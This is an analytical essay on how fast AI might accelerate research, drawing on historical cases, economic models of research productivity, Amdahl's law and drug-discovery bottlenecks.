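In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that large jumps are rare in areas that already receive a lot of effort. A large effort splits into many streams of work on smaller problems. When the field needs every stream to succeed, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. When the streams can replace one another, overall progress is roughly the sum of their contributions, and good and bad years largely cancel out as long as they don't hit all the streams at once. With 100 equal and independent streams, the total fluctuates only a tenth as much, relative to its size, as a single stream does. Researchers also tend to make the easy gains first, so any one insight becomes less likely to produce a big jump.

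As evidence they cite Grace and colleagues, who looked for large jumps and found few. A breakdown of the jumps by type of measure supports the argument more directly. Of the 88 jumps AI Impacts found, 73 were in its 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. Six other measures were closer to what a product is for, such as cotton cleaned per person per day. They had only two jumps, both smaller than a century of progress at the previous rate. People usually put more effort into a product's purpose than into any one feature, so we would expect this pattern if effort smooths progress, although six measures is a very small sample.

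Superconductors don't fit the argument so well, since physicists had spent 75 years looking for ones that work at higher temperatures when the record more than doubled in a single year. Shah and colleagues allow for such cases, writing that a large enough change of paradigm could create a new set of problems with a different rate of progress. A family of unexplored ceramics seems to have done so. The argument would also weaken if something, perhaps a tool that helps with every kind of research task, sped up all the streams together, because their good years would no longer be independent.

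Their claim is about how much AI improves for a given amount of computing power, data and research effort, so it sets no limit on how much AI improves in a year. They doubt that research productivity will jump, but if AI takes over AI research, they expect research effort to grow very quickly and see a significant chance of a large jump in how much AI improves per year.

### The Second World War

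Governments have occasionally increased the resources for research very quickly, as the United States did in the Second World War. In June 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt approved a committee of scientists to work on weapons, which a year later became the Office of Scientific Research and Development. According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), its annual budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after, a 23-fold increase in two years. It spent a total of $536 million on research and development, more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars, through over 2,500 contracts. The work produced nearly 8,000 inventions, 3,000 patents and 2,500 scientific articles.

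Radar was the office's largest programme. In 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, a device that generates microwaves strong enough for compact and precise radar. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began work that November with about 20 scientists. By January 1941 it was testing sets on MIT's roofs, and by 1943 much of the work had shifted from research to engineering and production. The staff grew to nearly 4,000 and helped develop more than 100 radar systems. By 1945 the armed forces had bought over $3 billion worth of radar.

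The atomic bomb took about six years, from the first official committee on uranium in the summer of 1939 to the test on 16 July 1945. The programme spent only a few hundred thousand dollars until 1941, but it expanded rapidly after the attack on Pearl Harbor. By May 1942 researchers were working on five ways to make material for a bomb, and they proposed to start building pilot plants for all five before they knew whether any would work. A team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction that December, but its reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. When the army took over the work of the Office of Scientific Research and Development in May 1943, the office had written contracts worth $19 million, a tiny part of the eventual cost. AI Impacts cites totals for the Manhattan Project of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars, with about 90%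 spent on factories and the production of nuclear material.

The main problem with penicillin was making enough of it. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and a team at Oxford purified the active substance a decade later but could not make much of it. In 1941 Howard Florey, a member of the team, went to the United States for help. American output was then about 10 million units a month, enough for ten patients. It reached 117.5 billion units a month in June 1944, and a year later it was nearly 650 billion a month, enough for about 650,000 patients. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

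### More input or higher productivity?

Most of the wartime speed-up probably came from higher input. The staff of the radar laboratory grew about 200-fold, and radar is unlikely to have improved 200 times as fast as it had under the first 20 people. The atomic programme deliberately gave up productivity for speed by pursuing five methods at once. The researchers had abandoned one method by the spring of 1943 and soon dropped another, so part of the money bought only insurance against the failure of the rest.

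Much of this input also came from other research. By October 1941, 78% of America's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists had already worked on the office's projects. Moving physicists to radar speeds up radar research but slows their previous work, so science as a whole gains much less than the field they join.

Productivity may have risen as well. The office could review a proposal within a week, and contractors usually started work weeks or months before they signed a contract. Researchers who had friends and relatives at the front worked with unusual intensity, and many dealt directly with the people who would use their inventions. These effects are hard to separate from the growth in the number of researchers, because radar systems have no single measure of performance comparable to a superconductor's critical temperature.

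The office also drew on earlier research. James Conant, one of its leaders, thought that the time for basic research was before a crisis, and that in wartime existing knowledge "had to be turned to good account". Physicists understood much of the science of radar before the war, and both nuclear fission and penicillin had already been discovered. The effort to make penicillin synthetically, without mould, lacked the necessary knowledge. Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture took part, and some scientists promised results within months, but they failed to find a practical method. The programme closed once the mould was producing enough penicillin.

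### After the war

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traces the effects of the wartime contracts to 1970. It compares clusters, each one technology in one county, by the share of their 1940s patenting that the office had funded. Patenting in heavily funded and unfunded clusters had followed parallel trends before the war. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones.

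The gap widened over time. Relative to prewar levels, a cluster with twice the wartime share of another had about 20% more patenting by 1960 and about 30% more by 1970. That looks like faster growth, though by less than one percentage point a year. Neither direct follow-up to the wartime inventions nor continued government funding explains it. Gross and Sampat think the contracts started local industries that then grew by themselves, as new firms appeared and others moved in. Firms that move in take their patents with them, so part of the gain may have been a loss to other places. But American patenting in the supported technologies pulled ahead of foreign patenting after the war, which suggests that the country as a whole gained too.

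The medical contracts may have mattered more after the war than during it. According to *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, they had mixed results during the war, but afterward the areas of research they supported grew rapidly, and drug companies adopted more scientific methods of finding medicines.

### Which cases reach 10 or 40?

The table gives rough speed-up factors where the figures allow a calculation. The factors for light and books compare rates of exponential growth, while the factor for nuclear weapons is the years of progress gained divided by the six years of the atomic programme.

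| Case | Measure | Speed-up factor | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | energy per weight | over 1,000 | one step, 1939–45 |
| Artificial light | peak intensity | about 140 | 1943–2008 |
| Superconductors | record temperature | about 140 | 1986–87 |
| Superconductors | record temperature at ordinary pressure | about 34 | 1986–93 |
| Land speed | record in miles per hour | about 90 | a brief burst of jet-car records |
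| Electronics in Middlesex County, home of MIT | patents | nearly 30 | peak during the war |
| Flight | record airspeed | about 8 | from 1956 |
| Books in Western Europe | growth in output | about 2.4 | after the printing press |

Four technologies pass 40 on some measure, and patenting in one county passes 10. Only light intensity stayed above 40 for decades, and few people had tried to improve it. Superconductors come closest to a jump in something a research community was already working hard to improve. Their record advanced by more than a century's worth of progress in one year and about 240 years' worth in seven, then barely moved for decades. Patenting in Middlesex County fell back after the war, but by 1960 it was again ten times its prewar level.

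Broader measures show much smaller changes. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the energy of particle accelerators, the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or the capacity of telecommunications since 1840. It also found none in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases treated with penicillin. Penicillin production grew about 65,000-fold between 1941 and 1945, but syphilis deaths were already falling, and an older drug worked nearly as well for patients who could tolerate it.

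## Do sudden gains in research productivity last?

The superconductor record may have stalled after its jump because research gets harder as a field advances. If each step takes more work than the last, a sudden gain in research productivity means researchers reach the harder steps sooner, and progress slows again. How long the gain lasts then depends on how quickly research productivity normally falls.

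### The normal decline

For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues measure progress by the growth of total factor productivity. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, this growth fell by a little under half while research input grew 23-fold, so research productivity fell 41-fold. It fell about 5% a year, halving every 14 years. Most of the decline reflects the growth in research input. In chips, the entire decline does, because density kept doubling on schedule.

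Crops follow a similar pattern. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have roughly doubled since the 1960s, at a fairly steady rate. To sustain that growth, the number of researchers had to grow almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

The crop figures depend on which research is counted. In their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), Bloom and colleagues count either research on seeds alone or research on both seeds and crop protection. Research productivity for corn falls by about 9% a year on the first measure and 5% on the second. For cotton, it falls on the first measure but rises by more than 2% a year on the second, so the decline is not quite universal.

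The appendix also tests whether the result depends on the wage used to calculate research input. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, in which case dividing spending by graduates' wages overstates the growth in research input. With two other wage series, research productivity for the whole economy falls by 4.1% or 4.4% a year, only slightly slower than with graduates' wages.

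Drugs are a useful check because Bloom and colleagues measure output as the number of new drugs approved per year, not as a percentage improvement. Research input grew ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then roughly doubled over the next seven years, so the overall fall was fivefold. However, the number of approvals doesn't measure how much each drug helps patients, and seven years is too short to tell whether the recovery lasted.

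### Are ideas scarcer, or worth less?

The choice between percentages and absolute amounts matters for crops as well as for chips. *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence* (Clancy, 2023) gives the example of American corn, whose yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008, while total agricultural research stayed roughly constant. As yields rose from 100 to 150 bushels per acre, the same yearly gain went from 1.5% growth to 1%.

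A different objection is that most progress comes from new kinds of technology. Breeding faster horses may get harder, but people invented cars instead. Bloom and colleagues partly answer this with measures that cover successive technologies. Medicine has moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, yet each year of life saved still takes more and more research. They find the same trend when they measure research output by the sales and market value of firms, which can switch to whichever technology is profitable. Clancy points out that a firm's profits can also rise because it enters a larger market, so this evidence is less direct.

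*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious recent challenge. It separates turning research spending into ideas from turning ideas into economic growth, two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine. It uses patents to represent ideas and matches them to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose over the period, and so did breakthrough patents per dollar. Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% near the end.

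The second step also seems to work within firms. Firms whose stock of patents grows faster tend to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this link has not weakened. Growth in sales per worker from other sources has declined. Asterisk suggests that markets are the problem, because less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. It also notes that the stock market now values the average patent less.

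Fort and colleagues acknowledge, though, that not all ideas are patented. The unpatented ones could include those that matter most for growth. The relationship between a firm's spending and its patents may also not be causal. The study weakens the claim that ideas are scarcer, but Fort and colleagues don't dispute that research input has risen about threefold since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed fairly flat.

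Ideas may also be losing their value sooner. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) examines American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that research now raises a firm's productivity by more than it used to. But rivals' research also seems to make a firm's results obsolete faster. If so, a company could have a surge in useful ideas and lose much of the benefit within a few years.

### Fewer disruptive papers?

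Citation data also suggest a decline. The usual index of how disruptive a paper is runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its predecessors, to 1, when nobody who cites it does. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA scores 0.62. A paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22, although it too led to a Nobel Prize.

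Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, calculated the index for 25 million papers and 3.5 million patents. The average fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010 for papers in the physical sciences, and from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010 for patents on drugs and medical technology. An earlier study of 2.9 million patents, listed in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), also found a decline.

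Critics led by Holst attribute the decline to the data. A paper with no recorded references gets the top score of 1, because nobody can cite predecessors that the database doesn't list. If such papers are more common in older records, the average score will fall over time even if science hasn't changed. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park and colleagues reply that the decline remains when they leave these papers out and use the critics' own dataset and index. They add that items other than research fell from 40% of the critics' sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010. This is a reasonable defence of the direction of the trend, but it also shows how much the averages depend on what a database counts as a paper.

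The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant, but there are now many more researchers, so the number per researcher has fallen. This conflicts with the rise in breakthrough patents per dollar, probably because the two studies define a breakthrough so differently. Several other studies find that disruption has increased in young or fast-changing fields such as AI and fetal surgery. Opening a new field may therefore be one way to temporarily avoid the decline.

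### What a tenfold gain leaves behind

A simple formula shows what the normal decline does to a sudden gain. Economists call it an idea production function, and this version goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of knowledge or technology, I is research input, and θ is the quality of research methods. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps. At λ = 1, doubling the input doubles growth, and a lower value means researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns. At β = 3, each time A doubles, the same research input yields an eighth as much growth.

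If λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues' data imply a β of 3.1 for the American economy and 0.2 for chip density. With the other wage series, the appendix gives 2.5 or 2.6 for the economy and still 0.2 for chips. Research productivity nevertheless fell faster for chips than for the economy, because density has doubled more than twenty times since 1971 and the small losses at each doubling added up.

Suppose that better methods permanently raise θ m-fold, all at once. Growth immediately rises m-fold, because A has not yet changed. As A rises above its old path, A^(−β) shrinks and growth slows. Growth is steady only when the rise in I^λ offsets the fall in A^(−β), which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as research input. That rate doesn't depend on θ, so growth returns to its earlier rate. With θ m times as high, the same growth rate requires A^β to be m times as high too, so A ends up m^(1/β)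 times as high as on its old path.

With a β of 3, a tenfold gain makes the final level of technology 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times what it would otherwise have been. With Bloom and colleagues' value of 3.1, the multiple is 2.1. For chips, where β is 0.2, it is 10^(1/0.2), or 100,000. In each case, a permanent improvement in methods raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

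The two results are much closer when measured in years of ordinary progress. At 4.3% a year, the American average in Bloom and colleagues' data, research input takes 54 years to grow tenfold. If λ is 1, a tenfold gain in research productivity has the same effect on A as a tenfold increase in input, so it eventually puts the economy 54 years ahead of its old path. Research input for chips grew by about 6.7% a year, so chips end up 34 years ahead. The value of β affects the percentage gain but not the number of years.

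We can also work out how quickly the speed-up fades. If progress was steady beforehand, then t years after the gain

speed-up factor = m / (m − (m − 1) × e^(−kt))

where k is λ times the growth rate of research input. For a tenfold gain with λ = 1, this gives:

| Time since the gain | Speed-up factor, whole economy | Speed-up factor, chips |
|---|---|---|
| at once | 10 | 10 |
| 1 year | 7.3 | 6.3 |
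| 5 years | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 years | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 years | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The first decade would bring about 43 years' worth of economic progress. Achieving a century's worth in that decade would require a 135-fold gain in research productivity. Achieving 40 years' worth in the first year would require a gain of about 100-fold, because the speed-up would fade noticeably within that year.

These figures are rough. The speed-up lasts longer if researchers duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, a factor of 10 takes about five and a half years to fall to 5, compared with less than three at λ = 1. The formula also assumes that discoveries take effect immediately. Fort and colleagues raise the deeper problem that one can always fit the equation to the data by choosing a different β for each period and industry. In the appendix, β ranges from 0.2 for chips to more than 6 for corn, and it is negative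 for cotton by one measure.

Their patent data suggest a smaller β for ideas than for productivity. β for patented ideas is 1 if patents per researcher stay constant as knowledge accumulates, and below 1 if they rise. A tenfold gain in research productivity would then leave the stock of patented ideas at least ten times as large. This fits with a β of 3 for the economy if a 1% increase in ideas raises the economy's productivity by only about a third of a percent. Either way, growth eventually returns to its old rate.

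An m-fold gain in research productivity raises growth m-fold forever only if β is zero. The economist Paul Romer assumed a β of zero in an influential 1990 model. But his model also implies that growth should have risen with the number of researchers, and it hasn't. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones concludes that a burst of progress from better AI would probably affect economic growth and Moore's law more at first than in the long run.

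### Electricity and computers

Productivity records for whole economies go back much further than those for most fields of research. Economic productivity growth is only a loose guide to research productivity, but these records can show whether the gains from a major technology faded.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reports that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only slightly more than half by the early 1920s. Factories first used electric motors to turn the shafts and belts that steam engines had driven. The larger savings came later, when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order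 the work required, but they often had to wait until the old factory wore out.

Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David links roughly half of this to the spread of electric motors. The speed-up across the economy lasted about half a century. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon (2016) estimates that total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, about three times as fast as in the decades before or since. Electricity was one of several causes, along with the car and the chemical industry. By 1970, when growth slowed again, productivity was nearly twice what it would have been at the slower rate.

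Computers brought a shorter surge. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, and then 1.5% or less for more than a decade. Growth was about twice as fast during the surge, so nine years brought about 18 years' worth of growth and left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. The economist John Fernald found that the later slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008 and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. He interprets the slowdown as a return to normal after an exceptional decade.

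Chip density kept doubling on schedule through both the surge and the slowdown. The surge ended in about 2004, probably because companies had finished the reorganisation that computers and the internet made possible, such as better control of stock in shops and warehouses. A company can make each such change only once, but it keeps the benefit.

### The industrial revolution

The industrial revolution is the best example of a gain that lasted. Benjamin Jones estimates that growth since then has been about 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half, through depressions and world wars.

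The Industrial Revolution was gradual by the standards of a research career. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its largest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. British income per person grew by well under 1% a year for the first few decades. The acceleration passes the threshold of 10 when we compare one era with another, but no single decade brought ten times as much progress as the decade before.

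Unlike electricity and computers, it also can't be explained by a single technology. Steam started slowly and eventually declined. Growth continued because railways, steel, chemicals, electricity and medicine came in turn, and because the number of people who could work on them kept growing. From the late nineteenth century, firms and governments also set up laboratories mainly to find new technologies.

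### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson treats the industrial revolution as the latest of several such changes. He fits a few exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled roughly every 225,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, and a third change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson points out that output grew by a factor of a few hundred under each earlier mode before the next began, and that industry may be approaching the same amount of growth.

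This would be a lasting speed-up, well beyond the threshold of 40. But the forecast rests on only two transitions, which are too few to show whether a third will happen and provide very little evidence about its size. The early data are also poor. Nobody recorded world output in 10,000 BC, so economists infer it from rough guesses about population and the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence. Under farming, output growth mostly meant more people, with little improvement in living standards, so it is an odd measure of research.

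A smooth acceleration might fit the same history. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that a larger population has more ideas and that better technology supports a larger population, so growth speeds up as population rises. This is hyperbolic growth, which would in theory become infinite at a fixed date, but the world population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell as richer families chose to have fewer children. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note that frictions in finite systems normally bend such growth into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite.

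*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find, but argues that people's ability to find them has generally improved more than enough to compensate. Its evidence is that growth has accelerated over most of history. On this view, the slowdown of the past 50 years is the exception. That is a fair reading of the past few thousand years, but it gives little reason to expect another acceleration in any particular decade.

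### Why some gains lasted

In the idea production function, long-run productivity growth depends on how fast research input grows. Doubling the number of researchers once therefore raises growth only temporarily, as better methods do. If American research input grew by 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, productivity growth would eventually double and stay at that rate. If research input stopped growing, even a tenfold gain in research productivity would keep productivity growth above its old rate for only about 21 years, and growth would continue to fall after that.

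The surge in computing fits this account fairly well. American research input kept growing at roughly its earlier pace, and productivity growth also returned to roughly its earlier pace. Researchers rushed into superconductor research after 1986, but such a rush cannot keep growing for long. Research on lasers had more room to grow because it started from so little.

In the industrial revolution, the gain itself made research input grow faster. New technology fed a larger population, and later it made people rich enough to spend years at school and to pay others to do research full-time. By contrast, a superconductor that works at a higher temperature does little to help researchers find the next one. Some inventions do directly help researchers improve on them, as when engineers use computers to design better chips, but so far this has not stopped research productivity for chips from falling.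 Whether feedback can sustain a faster pace depends on how strong it is relative to diminishing returns.

Human research input also cannot keep growing by 4% a year indefinitely. Much of its past growth came from moving a larger share of workers into research. Once that share stops rising, the number of human researchers can grow only as fast as the population, and the formula implies slower growth than today's even if research methods never get worse. A lasting speed-up would then need research input that can grow faster than the number of people, such as machines that can do the research themselves.

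## How much can research speed up if some steps stay slow?

Even a machine that can do research itself has to wait while cells grow, patients join a trial or a regulator reads an application. Computer designers have long faced a similar problem, because a faster processor does little for a program that spends most of its time waiting for data. They calculate the effect with Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the engineer Gene Amdahl. If one step takes up a share p of a project's time, and that step becomes n times as fast, then

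speed-up factor = 1 / (1 − p + p/n)

Suppose a project needs six months to design an experiment and six months to run it. If AI designs the experiment 100 times as fast, the design takes less than two days. The project still takes just over six months, so the speed-up factor is 1.98. Even an instant design would only double the project's speed. In Blekhman's example, reviewing the literature and generating hypotheses take up only 5% of a project, so if AI does both 100 times as fast, the project finishes less than 5% sooner.

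Under Amdahl's law, a year-long project can go 10 times as fast only if the steps that stay slow took up no more than 10% of the year. The limit is 2.5%, or about nine days, for a 40-fold speedup and 0.2%, or about 18 hours, for a 480-fold speedup.

These limits assume that people and money stay on the same tasks. A laboratory that no longer has to pay for design work can spend that money on more experiments, so its research should speed up somewhat more than the limits imply.

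### Jones's model

Benjamin Jones allows for this in a model that treats research as a large number of tasks. Humans can do all of them and machines can do some. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks so as to progress as fast as possible, at given wages and machine prices. The effect of AI then depends on three quantities:

- the automation share, γ, which is the fraction of tasks that machines do (microscopes and centrifuges count as machines too)
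- machine productivity, M, which is how good machines are, on average, at those tasks
- the strength of bottlenecks, θ, which determines how far good work on one task can make up for slow work on another.

If r is the output at a single task, then

rate of progress = constant × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

At θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, so a huge output at one task can make up for very low output at the others. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more, until at minus infinity only the weakest one matters. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/r. If r is the speed at which a task gets done, 1/r is the time it takes, so the harmonic average adds up the times, as Amdahl's law does. The harmonic average of 1 and infinity is 2, as in the example with two six-month steps. Jones (2026) says in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve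 Bank of San Francisco, that bottlenecks keep overall output finite even when output at some tasks is infinite.

AI can help by getting better at what machines already do or by taking over tasks from humans. Let λ be the multiple by which M rises, ρ the share of today's human tasks that humans still do afterwards, and s the share of research spending that now goes on machines. Then

speed-up factor = [λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ × (1 − s)]^(−1/b)

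where b = θ/(θ − 1). The first term in the square brackets represents the machine tasks and shrinks as machines improve. The second represents the remaining human tasks and shrinks only when machines take over more of them.

At θ = −1, b is ½ and the outer exponent is −2. If machines become infinitely good, the first term disappears, and the result is simple:

highest possible speed-up factor = 1 / S²

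where S is the share of today's spending that goes on tasks which stay slow. Amdahl's law would give 1/S. The square appears because the laboratory gains twice. If a third of the work becomes instant and free, the remaining two-thirds takes two-thirds of the time, which is a gain of 1.5. The laboratory can also move the money it has saved to the remaining tasks, which then go 1.5 times as fast.

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets s at one-third. If machines became infinitely good at all the tasks they do today, research would speed up by a factor of 1/(2/3)², or 2.25. This estimate is generous, because the non-labour third includes buildings, materials and laboratory equipment that AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, five-sixths of spending still goes to slow tasks, and the factor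 drops to 1.44.

Research can speed up much more if machines also take over tasks that humans do today. If infinitely good machines take over a quarter of those tasks, the limit is a factor of 4. If they take over 90%, it is a factor of 225. But the speedup also depends on how good the machines are. In another case Jones considers, machines already do half of all tasks and take over the rest without getting any better on average. Research then speeds up by a factor of only 2.25.

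### What the thresholds require

With s at one-third and θ at −1, the limit for infinitely good machines is (2ρ/3)^(−2). Setting this equal to a speed-up factor F gives

ρ = 1.5 / √F

For a factor of 10, ρ is 0.47, so machines must take over about 53% of the tasks that humans do now. A factor of 40 requires about 76%, and 480 requires about 93%. The same calculation for other values of θ shows how much depends on the strength of bottlenecks:

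| θ | Human tasks taken over for a factor of 10 | For 40 | For 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −½ | 30% | 56% | 81% |
| −1 | 53% | 76% | 93% |
| −2 | 68% | 87% | 98% |
| minus infinity | 85% | 96% | 99.7% |

These are minimum shares, since no real machine is infinitely productive. The next table shows the required rise in average machine productivity, again with θ at −1 and with machines doing half of all tasks at the start.

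| Human tasks taken over | Rise in M for a factor of 10 | For 40 | For 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 116-fold | impossible | impossible |
| 80% | 11-fold | about 590-fold | impossible |
| 90% | 6-fold | 48-fold | impossible |
| 95% | 5-fold | 27-fold | about 2,800-fold |
| 100% | 4-fold | 18-fold | about 210-fold |

When the share of tasks automated is near the minimum needed for a given speedup, automating slightly more helps as much as a very large improvement in the machines. Raising the share of human tasks automated from 60% to 80% cuts the machine improvement needed for a tenfold research speedup from 116-fold to 11-fold.

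Two of the assumptions make the thresholds look too easy to reach. The first is that everything a laboratory now spends on machines becomes infinitely productive. If half of that money, a sixth of the total budget, instead goes on equipment and buildings that don't improve, research can speed up by at most a factor of 36, even if AI takes over every human task. It therefore never reaches the threshold of 40. A factor of 10 requires AI to take over about 78% of human tasks, rather than 53%.

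The second assumption is that a laboratory can hire as many extra researchers as it can afford at today's wages. Laboratories can't all do this at once. If the number of researchers is fixed, the limit for infinitely good machines falls from 2.25/ρ² to 1.5/ρ², and the three thresholds require about 61%, 81% and 94%.

All these factors describe the immediate effect, before diminishing returns slow progress again.

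The share of slow tasks varies widely between fields. Jones thinks extremely capable AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where nearly all of it is experiments. Research on AI itself happens almost entirely on computers, though it needs a lot of computing power.

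### Two tests from the past

Some research tasks have already become millions of times faster. Economists spend much of their time on regressions, which estimate how one quantity varies with others. Jones says a regression on a very large data set would take a lifetime by hand but takes a computer seconds or minutes. Yet economics does not seem to have advanced ten times as fast since statistical software appeared, although Jones concedes that nobody knows quite how to measure this. Economists still need a good question, suitable data and a way to tell cause from coincidence. New tools can also create new work for people. In a response to the paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall notes that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, but humans still do a large share of the important ones.

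This is good evidence that bottlenecks exist but weak evidence of how strong they are. Suppose calculation used to take up a tenth of the cost of research in economics. With θ at −1, making it infinitely fast would speed up the field by a factor of 1.2. With θ at −0.1, meaning much weaker bottlenecks, the factor would be 3.2. Nobody can measure progress in economics, so an observer could easily miss a gain of that size. Economics therefore counts against a θ of zero or above, which would have allowed an explosion of progress, but it can't show that θ is as low as −1.

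AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a newer example. Knowing a protein's shape is a small part of designing a drug that acts on it. Researchers first have to show that the protein matters in the disease. Cells also alter proteins after making them, for instance by attaching phosphate groups, which changes what the proteins do. Chemists then need a compound that acts strongly enough on the protein without serious side effects, and have to test it in cells, animals and people. If finding protein shapes were 2% of the cost of developing a drug, making them free would speed up development by about 4% in Jones's model.

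Jones doesn't expect AlphaFold to bring a tenfold gain in the discovery of cancer drugs. It is too early to check, because researchers have had most of the predicted structures only since 2022 and a new drug often takes ten years to develop. Jones makes a similar point about GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew. Researchers can use such a list to decide where to look, but they still have to find out which materials are useful.

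### Drug discovery

The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

Over the same decades, several steps of drug research improved at least as fast as computer chips. *When Quality Beats Quantity* repeats a list of these gains from the 2012 review. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the first genomes were sequenced in the 1970s. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays came to require less than a thousandth of the labour it had 50 years earlier. The cost of screening, in which machines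 test large collections of compounds against a protein, fell tenfold from the mid-1990s.

In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell favours the explanation that these steps were not what held drug research back. Companies choose which compounds to test in people by trying them on disease models, such as mice with tumours or cells in a dish. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks compounds as tests in patients would. Without high predictive validity, better chemistry mostly yields more compounds that work in mice but fail in people.

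A simple calculation shows why predictive validity matters so much. Suppose the true merits of the candidates follow a bell curve, a model's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with those merits, and the company picks the candidate with the best score. With 100 candidates, the chosen one is on average 1.0 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. If faster screening lets the company test 10,000 candidates instead, the chosen one is on average 1.5 standard deviations better. The company could get the same improvement with the original 100 candidates by raising the correlation to about 0.6, for example with a better mouse model.

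This bottleneck has probably grown tighter. Good disease models, such as infected animals for testing antibiotics, led to good drugs. The patents on those drugs ran out, and cheap generic copies now make up over 90% of American prescriptions, compared with about a third in 1994. A new antibiotic or antidepressant has to compete with them, so companies have moved to diseases with poor models, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers. They also have little reason to improve the models, because once a better model has led to a drug that works in patients, competitors can copy the approach for free. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials on the basis of models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considers inadequate.

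Slow steps alone can't explain Eroom's law. In Jones's model, a better tool might do very little, but it never makes research less productive. The hundredfold fall in productivity must have come from other causes, such as competition from generics, harder diseases and the end of risky patient experiments that doctors considered normal in the 1950s. Better tools may have prevented an even steeper fall.

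Still, the record makes very weak bottlenecks implausible. Suppose chemistry and sequencing each took up a tenth of research spending. If θ were zero, an 800-fold gain in chemistry and a billion-fold gain in sequencing would together have raised productivity about 15-fold. Other causes would then have had to lower it 1,500-fold to produce the observed fall. If θ were −1, the two gains would have raised productivity only about 1.5-fold, and other causes would have had to lower it about 150-fold.

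The decline stopped in about 2010. Drug approvals had been 20 to 30 a year and have since roughly doubled. There were 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, and 25 of the 2025 approvals were for rare diseases (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). Scannell calls the improvement modest compared with the earlier fall and points out that the average new drug now suits fewer patients.

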